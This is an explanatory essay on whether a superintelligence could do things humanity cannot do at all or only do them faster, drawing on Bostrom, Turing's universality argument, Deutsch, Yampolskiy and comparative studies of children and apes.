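# Could a superintelligence do things humans cannot do at all, or only do the same things faster and more cheaply?

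## What the question asks, and what "cannot" may mean

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who expect such systems to arrive disagree about whether the systems could do things humans cannot do at all, or only do the same things faster and more cheaply.

Humans build aeroplanes and rockets and talk to each other across oceans. Chimpanzees never will, however many there are and however long they have, unless they evolve into a cleverer animal. The question is whether a superintelligence could do anything useful that is similarly beyond human civilisation, so that humanity could not do it even by working at it until the end of the universe.

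Someone who answers no may still think a superintelligence could have a far larger memory than any person, follow thousands of trains of thought at once, and settle in a week a problem that would occupy human mathematicians for centuries. They claim only that the list of solvable problems would stay the same, whereas someone who answers yes expects it to grow. From here on, a qualitative gap is a task that one party can do and the other cannot, under stated limits of time, tools and people. An efficiency gap is a task that both can do, but that one can do with less time, money or labour.

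The question compares a superintelligence with human civilisation as a whole, not with an individual. It also excludes cases where civilisation builds an advanced AI to do the task, because then everything the AI achieved would count as a human achievement too. Even with these two conditions, much of the disagreement comes from what "cannot" means.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes all three. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual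 tasks that humans "just can't in practice", and it need not be any faster or better at the things humans already do. Bostrom compares this third form to the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a certain mental capacity. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the book also requires such a system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

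The forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching together would be only a little quicker than one, because the job is hard to divide. Groups also lose time talking to each other. A single mind that is fast enough seems able to do anything a comparable group can do. The main possible exception is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and habits of thought, but even that is doubtful, since one fast mind could try the different approaches in turn.

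Whether quality is really distinct from speed is more contentious. An undated *FAQ* on superintelligence argues that it is, because no amount of speeding up a dog's brain would make it equivalent to a human one. That seems right, but it shows only that speed cannot replace quality somewhere below the human level. It leaves open whether there is a further step above the human level, and the *FAQ* says only that some people think there is.

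A commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* proposed a test for telling gains in speed from gains in quality. As a system gets steadily faster, the time it needs for any fixed task falls steadily, but as its quality steadily improves, the time for certain tasks may drop suddenly. His example is programs that find approximate answers to problems too hard to solve exactly. A faster program might take 10% less time on every problem. A program that guarantees answers closer to the best possible one can suddenly turn a very slow task, such as "find a solution within 15% of the optimum", into a quick one. Another participant objected that the line is blurry in practice, because a program that searches through possible designs vastly faster may look, from outside, exactly like one that generates better ideas. So the distinction is real enough for a single fixed task, but an observer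 who sees only the results may not be able to tell which kind of improvement produced them.

Bostrom separates a system's direct reach, which is what it can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building tools or other systems. His three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. For example, a speed superintelligence that could not solve a problem itself could spend the equivalent of centuries designing a quality superintelligence to solve it.

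The same reasoning applies to humans. If humanity can build a superintelligence, then humanity's indirect reach includes whatever that superintelligence can do, and the answer to the opening question is no by definition. This is why the ban on handing the task to an AI is needed. Any interesting difference has to lie in direct reach, or in indirect reach with some kinds of tools excluded.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

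In its strictest sense, "cannot" means that no amount of time and paper would help. For example, nobody can write one third as a decimal that ends, because the threes never stop. Mathematicians have proved deeper impossibilities of this sort, the best known being the halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past the human level, counts the halting problem among the limits on any superintelligence. Since humans and machines share these limits, a difference in principle would require a task that a superintelligence could do but humans could not, even with endless paper. Whether such a task exists depends on whether a person with a pencil has universality, the property of a computer that can run any program given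 enough time and memory.

In ordinary speech, "cannot" more often means "not with the time and resources humanity has". A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. If everyone now alive had laid out a new order every second since the Big Bang, they would have got through fewer than 10^28 of them. The task is logically possible, but there isn't enough time to finish it. A superintelligence that tried the orders one by one would also fail. But very few useful problems require checking every possibility. As Genewein and colleagues point out, the known limits on computation often describe the worst case, and approximate methods often do well with far less computation. A practical gap between humans and a superintelligence could therefore open wherever one finds a shortcut that the other would not find in the time available.

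People also say "cannot" of things they could not have done unaided but can understand once shown. Someone who has spent an hour stuck on a crossword clue may see at once why the answer is right when a friend supplies it. Some discoveries by machines may be like this, with humans unable to make them unaided but learning them from ordinary textbooks ten years later.

Lastly, a person may be unable to do something before a rival does it. If two travellers try to book the last seat on a flight, the one who types faster gets it and the other cannot. Either could have booked the seat alone, so a difference in efficiency is enough to produce this kind of "cannot".

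People who use "cannot" in different senses can argue for a long time even though their claims are compatible. Bostrom defines quality superintelligence by what humans cannot do in practice, which is a claim about time and resources. A critic who replies that a human with unlimited paper could in principle follow every step the machine takes may well be right, but does not contradict him. Pointing out that a company or an army that always moves second will lose does not contradict the critic either, because the critic's claim is only about what is possible in principle.

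### Who is on the human side

The answer also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. No single person with only a thermometer and a notebook can forecast next week's weather for a continent, but national weather services do it every day with satellites, computers and thousands of staff. If a machine produced equally good forecasts, the gap between it and the lone person would be qualitative, while the gap between it and the weather services would be at most one of efficiency.

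Definitions of superintelligence differ on this point. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compares the machine with the best human brains in practically every field, that is, with outstanding individuals. Participants in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion pointed out that present-day humanity as a whole is already far more capable than any individual. One of them remarked that Wal-Mart and South Korea have much more breadth and problem-solving power than any living person. If outdoing individuals were enough, institutions would already count as superintelligent, and it would be true but not very informative to say that a superintelligence can do things no individual human can do.

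Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. They use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and reserve "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a specialised research field or a large corporation, working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. The system must reliably outperform the best that such a group could achieve, whether the result comes from one gifted member or from a team of the ideal size. It must also do the work in less time, by a factor of perhaps ten or more.

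The definition includes a date because better tools and education make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising a bar defined by human performance. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by first inventing one and then letting it solve the task, which Genewein and colleagues regard as clearly against the spirit of the term. They judge that humans could not do this with 2010 technology and ten years. The particular year is a convention. Some of a machine's advantage over the 2010 experts may shrink against experts with the tools of 2026, and it would be a mistake to attribute that part of the difference to human minds.

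They also considered and rejected a different definition, on which a system counts as superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They objected that this could set a much higher bar, since people who use AI as a tool may keep up for a long time. They also objected that the definition makes it easy to forget that, even when humans can add no more thinking, they are still needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

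The DeepMind bar does not separate the two kinds of gap, because "outperform" covers both. A system would clear the bar if it produced somewhat better versions of everything the experts produced, in one year instead of ten, even if it did nothing they could not do. Genewein and colleagues accept this when they discuss scale. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of copies of human-level AI systems, running at many times human speed, would fall short of superintelligence.

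The report also takes seriously the possibility that the gap might only ever be one of efficiency. Its co-author Alexander Lerchner has proposed an "abstraction barrier". AI systems that learn mainly from human writing may recombine human concepts superbly but be unable to form new ones from raw experience. The report argues that a model trained on nothing later than pre-Newtonian science would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If the barrier is real, such a system would be superhuman only in speed and memory. The example is not decisive, because no single human of that period could have made the leap either. Humans reached relativity through the combined contributions of many people over generations. The report leaves open whether a large society of AI systems that could run experiments would do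 the same.

### What an average leaves out

Behind these definitions is a mathematical measure of intelligence that seems at first to favour the view that all differences are differences of degree. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Both are also among the authors of the DeepMind report. In their model an agent, written π, repeatedly takes an action and receives back an observation and a reward. Everything that responds to the agent is its environment, written μ, so a game of chess is an environment and so is a puzzle or a job. Rewards in an environment add up to at most 1, and V is the total that the agent can expect to collect there. The agent's score is a weighted sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

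$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count much more than complicated ones.

On this scale, intelligence ranges continuously from an agent that acts at random to a theoretical optimum that no computer can run. Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally, but they take from it the idea that superintelligence lies beyond human-level AI on the same continuum, so nobody needs to define the exact point where one becomes the other.

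A superintelligence need not simply have more of what humans have. An environment that needs 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, while one that needs 30 bits has a weight of about one billionth. Suppose the first agent gets full marks in the 30-bit environment and the second gets nothing there at all. This is a complete qualitative gap, but it moves their scores apart by only a billionth. If the second agent does better in the 10-bit environment by a tenth of a percent, that advantage outweighs its failure in the 30-bit environment about a thousand times over.

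Legg and Hutter's own example, which uses a real machine, also shows that an agent with a lower overall score can do something that a higher-scoring agent cannot do at all. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets very high reward in chess but almost none in any other environment, so its overall score is very low. They rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past, although that program would be hopeless at chess.

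*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, criticizes the measure for this. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines an agent's score. The problems on which people and superintelligences might differ, such as designing a drug or proving a deep theorem, are not among the simplest. Also, nobody can compute the measure exactly, and nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether humans would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

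None of this counts against the score as a definition of general ability, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted. But the total could rise smoothly under either answer to the opening question. Genewein and colleagues allow that actual systems may have jagged abilities compared with humans, well ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

### Questions to put to a single case

If totals cannot settle the question, we have to look at individual tasks. Theory is of limited help. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can tell today whether a superintelligence could cure all kinds of diseases or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics. The proven limits hold exactly, but they rarely rule out a good approximation, and often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and try it. Tasks that machines have already done, or that we can at least describe in detail, are a better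 place to look.

For any such task, it helps to ask separately whether humans can find the result, whether they can check it, and whether they can understand it. For example, someone who has forgotten the code of a combination lock may never guess it, but can check a suggested code in two seconds by pulling on the shackle. There is nothing further to understand, because the code has no reason behind it. Trials can also show that a medicine works long before anyone knows why. When people call a machine's achievement "beyond human reach", they may mean that humans could not find the result, that they could not check it, or that they could not understand it.

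The kind of gap between humans and a superintelligence also depends on what would close it. More time helps a person who is slow, but not one who has to act before a rival. More labour helps when the work can be divided, which is hardly true of searching for a single fact on the internet. Better equipment can help a great deal, provided one says in advance which equipment counts as a human tool and which counts as the AI itself. If a generous but realistic amount of all three would let humans match the AI, the gap is one of efficiency under those limits; otherwise it is qualitative, at least until someone shows humans the answer.

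## A person running a computer program by hand

One argument for expecting only an efficiency gap is that everything a computer does consists of very simple steps. A person could carry out any one of them with pencil and paper. Even a superintelligent AI is a computer program, so a person with enough paper and time could work through the whole program and arrive at the same answers. If that is right, a superintelligence could do nothing that is impossible for humans in the strictest sense.

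The premises come from a paper that is older than electronic computers.

### Turing's person with a pencil

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, set out to show that no mechanical method can tell, for every formula of logic, whether it has a proof. He first had to define a mechanical method exactly, which he did by analysing what people do when they calculate. The word "computer" then meant a person. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that many thousands of people in business, government and research did calculations by rote for a living.

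Turing breaks the work of a person calculating by hand into steps too small to divide further. The person writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, though the squares could just as well form a single line, as on a tape. There are only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only a few squares at a glance, which is why most people have to compare 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 digit by digit to tell whether they are equal. The person also has only finitely many "states of mind" that matter to the calculation. In a single step, the person may change one symbol or shift attention a short way along the tape, and may also enter a new state of mind. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

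A machine can do all of this, and it is now called a Turing machine. One of Turing's examples prints 0 and 1 alternately forever and needs only four rules. In state one, it prints 0, moves right and enters state two. In state two, it moves right again and enters state three. In state three, it prints 1, moves right and enters state four. In state four, it moves right again and returns to state one.

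A person can calculate anything a Turing machine can, because the machine's table of rules is already a list of instructions that a person can follow. The hand-calculation argument needs only this claim. It doesn't need the converse, the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The thesis is much harder to establish. Logicians still disagree about whether anyone could prove it, and Turing thought that all arguments for it must rest on intuition.

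Turing then showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. He used a standard code to write each machine's table of rules as a string of symbols. The four rules above become a single 47-digit number. His universal machine starts with such a string on its tape. At each step it looks up the rule that applies, works out what the other machine would do, and writes down the result. It needs only a different string to run a different program, which is also why one laptop can run both a chess game and a spreadsheet. By 1948 Turing had applied the idea to people, writing that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps to strict discipline "is in effect a universal machine" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

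The argument also assumes that an AI is a program that a person could run by hand. Current AI systems run on digital computers, and a Turing machine can compute anything a digital computer can. If a program makes random choices, the person can roll dice. The assumption would also hold for an AI running on a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though often extremely slowly.

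The premise might not hold for a different kind of machine. The encyclopedia's article describes a hypothetical machine that completes each step in half the time of the previous one, and so finishes infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step took. Such a machine could solve the halting problem, and a person with a pencil could not reproduce its work. Whether the laws of physics allow such a machine is an open question. No one has built one, so the argument holds for the AI systems that people expect.

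### From calculating to understanding

So far the argument is only about calculating. Three well-known writers have gone further and concluded from universality that humans could also understand whatever a superintelligence understands.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post, about Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people will transcend their biology by about 2045. He objects to the notion that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. His analogy begins with finite automata, simple theoretical machines with a fixed amount of memory. They cannot do certain easy tasks that Turing machines can, such as checking that every opening bracket in a text of any length has a closing one. No machines are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, because above a certain threshold every machine can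 simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. Aaronson grants that a person who thought ten thousand times faster than us would be impressive, but he argues that we could understand a history made by such minds if we played it in "extreme slow motion". At that ratio, a single day would take us about 27 years.

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan says in *interview with greg egan* (2009) that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could do if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, except respond to outside events in real time. He suspects that something broadly similar is true of what minds can understand. If we met aliens with a billion years' head start, he believes we could understand whatever they told us, given enough patience and "a very large notebook". This is partly because he thinks "advanced" science mostly consists of fairly simple manipulation of unfamiliar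 ideas, and that plenty of card games have more complicated rules (same interview, reposted in Blackford, 2010, *Aurealis interview 2009*).

Aaronson and Egan both draw conclusions about what a mind can understand from what a machine can compute, and Egan rightly uses the word "suspect" for that step. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, tries to argue for it. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch divided his answer into hardware and software.

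On hardware, Deutsch argues that a brain can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and that people can remove those limits by adding to their brains the same technology that makes the AI fast. On software, the question is whether there are concepts that humans inherently cannot grasp. Deutsch cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we cannot, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes cannot. Deutsch replies that if a special part of the aliens' brains made this possible, that part would still be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by signals. An artificial device could send the same signals, so a person with the device could think the same thoughts.

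Deutsch has in mind science, art, falling in love, and being good or evil, as well as arithmetic. He regards telling a story round a campfire as the same kind of creative activity as forming a scientific explanation. He also holds that humans can explain anything that can be explained, a universality in explanation analogous to universality in computing.

Deutsch's claim that any specialised brain part must be a computer relies on a physical principle he proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his formulation and points out that it is a completely different claim from Turing's. Many scientists would accept the principle, but Turing's 1936 paper doesn't establish it. Deutsch's comparison is also a problem, because someone who has attached an alien's or an AI's best component to their own brain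 is no longer an ordinary human, and the component wouldn't count as human technology under any definition that fixes that technology at a certain date.

### How long the calculation would take

"Enough time" to run a program by hand can mean thousands of years. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, for every token it writes. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. A person who did one operation a second, without sleeping or making a mistake, would need about 6,300 years to produce one token. Eight billion people who divided the work perfectly would need 25 seconds.

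Training takes far more operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a model released in 2023. The table gives the times on the same assumptions.

| Task | Operations | One person | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 2 × 10^11 | 6,300 years | 25 seconds |
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10^14 | 6.3 million years | 7 hours |
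| A million tokens of reasoning | 2 × 10^17 | 6.3 billion years | 290 days |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^17 years | 80 million years |

These assumptions overstate how fast people could do the work. Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes most people a minute or more. At a minute per operation, every time in the table would be 60 times longer, and training GPT-4 would take all of humanity about 4.8 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. A model also calculates in layers, each of which needs the results of the one before, so most of the eight billion people would spend their time waiting for others to finish. The parameters alone, written 500 to a page on both sides of ordinary paper, would make a stack about 10 kilometres high.

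We can just about imagine everyone in the world working together to run a finished model by hand. Under generous assumptions, they would produce about 3,500 tokens a day, which is a few pages. Training the model by hand would be inconceivable, even with everyone working on it.

### Following rules without understanding them

Suppose someone did all this and, after many ages, produced the superintelligence's answer to a question in physics. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to Egan that this person still wouldn't understand the answer. He had in mind the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce sensible answers. The room seems to the people outside to contain a Chinese speaker, but the person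 in it doesn't know what any of the characters mean.

The argument's own premises support Gwern here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a mechanical method as one that requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from the person who carries it out. Turing similarly described his planned electronic computer as solving problems that clerks could solve by working to fixed rules "and without understanding". A clerk who multiplied columns of figures for an observatory in 1900 didn't have to know that the figures predicted an eclipse. If the method worked only for people who understood it, it wouldn't be mechanical, and the proof that a person can imitate any machine would fail.

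One common answer to Searle is that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese even if the person doesn't. That may be a good answer about whether machines can think, but it does not help Egan, who wanted humans themselves to understand what the aliens had to say, rather than just be part of a system that understands it.

A better reply is that the person need not follow the rules blindly. They can stop at any point, ask the program about simpler cases, and have it explain its answer in smaller and smaller steps, much as people learn difficult subjects from teachers. If Egan is right that advanced ideas consist of simple steps applied to unfamiliar concepts, a patient student should eventually understand them. But that understanding would come from the explanations rather than from running the program. Universality doesn't establish whether every idea can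 be broken down far enough for a human to follow, because that depends on the ideas and on human minds.

The person in the room may not be able to check the result either. If the superintelligence has made a subtle error in its physics, the person will reproduce it even if they do every sum correctly.

### Short memories and small brains

Some critics deny that people are universal computers, because a universal machine needs unlimited memory and no brain has it.

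Turing built this limit into his account. He justifies his definitions by the fact that human memory is "necessarily limited", and when a calculation seems to need a more complicated state of mind, the person can write more symbols on the paper instead. To imitate the AI, the person needs only enough paper to match its finite storage, which in the example above is the 10-kilometre stack, plus some working space. Turing also imagines a worker who does one step at a sitting and then leaves a note that says how to go on. If the worker died, a successor could follow the note, so the work could continue for generations.

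Paper is less obviously a substitute for memory when the task is to understand something, since understanding often seems to require holding several things in mind at once. Hall (2007), who asks in *Self-improving AI* whether any learner could improve itself without limit, is fairly optimistic about this. Hall admits that people cannot picture four-dimensional objects, but says they can find ways to represent them and predict their properties, and that this gets easier with practice. For example, a square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, and anyone who sees why the number doubles can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16.

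A more awkward objection is that the argument also applies to much simpler things than people. A universal machine needs only a small table of rules. If somebody could rewire an ant's few hundred thousand neurons to follow such a table, and gave the ant a very long tape, it could also run any program. The cheap chip in a washing machine can already do so, given enough extra memory. By the same argument, the chip would differ from a great mathematician only in speed, which few people would accept.

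Deutsch accepts much of this. He told Patel that it should be possible to give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. An ape has much less memory than a human, but he doubts this would matter greatly, since people use only a fraction of what they know at once. He adds that the project would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside a deficient brain. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes a partly similar view in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He thinks it entirely possible that a dog with thousands of years of training would learn to play decent chess, though he concedes that this is speculation until somebody can test it on an accurate simulation of a dog.

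A person can read a new set of instructions and follow it without being rewired, while an ant can't. This difference seems important, and it explains why the argument applies to people as they are but to ants only if they are rewired. But the chip also takes new instructions without any change to its wiring, so even simple machines can run any program. Two minds can both have this ability and still differ enormously in what they think of doing. If humans are the equals of a superintelligence in some more interesting way, it must be because of the programs they already have, which is why Deutsch puts so much weight on explanation.

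### Where among humans the threshold lies

If there is a threshold above which a mind can explain anything, some people may fall below it. Patel raised this with Deutsch, citing a literacy survey in which between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, an early result in quantum computing. If not, he suggested, that would count against the theory that all humans are universal explainers.

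Deutsch answered that brain damage prevents some people from learning such things, but that the difficulties of a group this large must come from software, meaning knowledge, culture and motivation. He compared its members to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin, and whose brain is capable of learning it, but who will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to flee to a foreign country and soon spoke languages they had never intended to learn.

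Patel found this hard to believe, and asked why people would choose to do badly on tests and then choose lower-paid work as well. He also cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about as high as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere. Parents might unknowingly treat children differently because of some trait that twins share, and that treatment might then affect IQ.

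Deutsch's reply doesn't identify the trait, and Patel is right that inherited differences in ability would be a simpler explanation. But the twin studies only measure who scores higher under present conditions, so they don't show whether the person with the lower score could learn quantum computing in two hundred years of good teaching. Nobody has run that experiment, so Deutsch's claim is hard to confirm or refute.

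Hall takes seriously the possibility of a threshold within the human range. He suggests that the average person may fall just short of being able to learn without limit, and that people like Newton and Einstein saw things others could not have seen "no matter how long they took". He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would keep improving itself.

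This damages the argument less than it first seems to, because the question compares a superintelligence with humanity, and humanity can do whatever its ablest members can do. Hall gives most weight to the scientific community, which is not limited by any one person's memory or lifespan, and he sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. But if some people cannot see what Newton saw however long they try, then more time does not always make up for less ability, and there could be a similar gap between Newton and a superintelligence. Hall relies on science's record of repeatedly outgrowing its own assumptions, but a record of solved problems would not include a kind of problem that scientists have never managed to notice.

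### Tasks that no human can learn

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in a later paper, *Human ≠ AGI*, that such problems exist and that computers already solve some of them. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so humans are not general if another agent can learn even one task that they can't. His examples include estimating what people look like from recordings of their voices, working out a password from the sound of typing, and telling a person's sex, age and smoking habits from a photograph of the back of the eye. AI programs could already do all of these to some degree in 2020.

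Hall also borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut a newborn's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres into a fixed random order, all the information would still arrive. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. More generally, Hall writes, learners need built-in assumptions to learn quickly, but stronger assumptions narrow the range of things they can learn. He answers that mathematicians have described an ideal method of prediction that finds every regularity in any data. No computer can run it, but there seems to be no limit to how closely one can approximate it.

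The hand-calculation argument is a reply to both kinds of example. Someone who has the program that examines eye photographs can run it on paper. If it took ten billion operations per photograph, one person would need about 320 years at one operation per second, but 100,000 people in perfect coordination would finish in 28 hours. The child with the shuffled nerve could grow up and study a written record of the signals. Fibres that usually carry similar signals are probably neighbours, so he or she could reconstruct the picture using a great many tables. This wouldn't restore sight, but it would answer questions about what was in front of the eye.

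This argument doesn't refute Yampolskiy, given his definitions, because he is writing about what humans without computers can learn efficiently. To show that a task is impossible for humans, he proposes to estimate how fast an average person could work on it and then check whether 120 years, a generous lifespan, would be enough. At one operation a second, 120 years allows just under four billion operations. Producing a single token by hand with the model above would take more than fifty times that many, so by his test it is impossible for a human.

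Yampolskiy's claim and Turing's are therefore compatible. In his 2017 paper, Yampolskiy explains that some experts think human-level intelligence is special because, under the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited resources is equivalent to a universal machine. The equivalence no longer holds once he limits the person's resources to one lifetime. It might be partly restored if all of humanity were counted together. Yampolskiy says that an AI combining all the abilities of existing programs would outperform any single person on average, but "perhaps not humanity as a whole".

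### Running a program and inventing it

All the calculations above assume that the person is given the finished program, which may be the argument's most serious weakness. Being able to play a simple Schubert tune from sheet music is no evidence that someone could have written it, and the same is true of following a program by hand.

Human researchers devised GPT-4's training method, so in principle other humans could follow it by hand from the beginning, though it would take them the 80 million years given in the table. A superintelligence that other AIs designed might come from a method that no human had ever thought of.

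In principle, a person could find and run a superintelligence's program without being given it. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the person could list all possible programs in order of length and try them. Some programs never stop, so the person would have to alternate between them, running the first for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on. Every program would eventually get as many steps as it needs, including the superintelligence. But each additional bit of length doubles the number of candidates, and a model with 100 billion parameters is more than a trillion bits long. The person would also have to recognise the right program among all those that produce wrong answers that sound convincing.

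Someone who works through an AI's program on paper has still handed the task to an AI, which the comparison excludes. The AI is running on people instead of chips, but it is hard to see why that should make a difference. Deutsch's claim avoids this problem because he thinks people would come up with the explanations themselves, but his is the claim that nobody has proved.

### Which "cannot" the argument rules out

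The argument does show that no answer from an AI running on an ordinary computer is strictly impossible for humans to produce, because they could write down the same answer given the program and unlimited time and paper. A superintelligence could solve problems that are uncomputable for us only if it ran on some physical process that no Turing machine can imitate.

The argument allows that a superintelligence could still do things humanity lacks the time and resources to do, so it is not an objection to Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence.

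It also doesn't cover results that humans could not have found but might understand once somebody showed them. A person can carry out every step of a program without understanding any of it. People can also understand results they didn't work out themselves. For example, most people who can explain why the Earth's orbit around the Sun gives us seasons have never calculated an orbit.

Egan made an exception for events in real time, and so conceded the case of the rival. A pilot who worked out the autopilot's next correction by hand would get the right answer, but much too late to prevent a crash.

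## Chimpanzees and humans

Nearly everyone sees a qualitative gap between chimpanzees and humans. Many people who think a superintelligence could do things humans cannot do at all argue from this gap. They point out that a somewhat better brain gave humans many abilities that no other ape has, and they expect a brain better than ours to have a similar effect.

The strength of the analogy depends on what produced the gap between chimpanzees and humans. If humans think in a way that apes can't, there may be further ways of thinking that humans lack. But if humans are only a little better than apes at learning from each other, and the benefits have accumulated over thousands of generations, it is less clear that a similar gap could open between humans and a superintelligence. Psychologists who give the same tests to different species have found some evidence for each explanation.

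### Three times as many neurons

The human brain is roughly three times the size of a great ape's, according to *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). The number of neurons differs by about the same factor. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue into an even liquid and count the cell nuclei in small samples. They found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and estimate about 28 billion for a chimpanzee. The human count is about what they would expect in a primate brain of that size, so in this respect the human brain is an enlarged primate brain.

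The number of neurons alone can't explain the gap, because an African elephant has about three times as many as a human. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours. The location of the neurons clearly matters, and the way they connect presumably does too, but nobody can yet predict from an animal's brain what the animal will be able to learn.

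### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues prefer the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special skills for communicating with other people and learning from them, and that children use those skills to learn everything else. If so, there should be an age at which children are already far ahead of apes in dealing with others but no better at dealing with objects. Under the alternative, which they call the general intelligence hypothesis, a bigger brain made humans better at thinking in general, so they should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of test.

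Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were still years away from school. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward while the experimenter moved it, or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were about people, such as following someone's gaze or working out what someone had tried and failed to do. The table shows the share of trials each group got right, both overall for each kind of task and for five individual tasks.

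| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Recognising what someone meant to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Adding quantities | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

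The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and the children did twice as well on the social ones. This is roughly what the cultural hypothesis predicts. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead have a general talent for reasoning about hidden causes, including intentions. The children also did better at some physical tasks that depend on a hidden cause, such as working out from a rattle which container held the reward.

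The equal scores do not mean that chimpanzees reason about objects as well as people do. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and would never learn what the children were going to learn at school. Herrmann and colleagues attribute the later difference largely to teaching, and think that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

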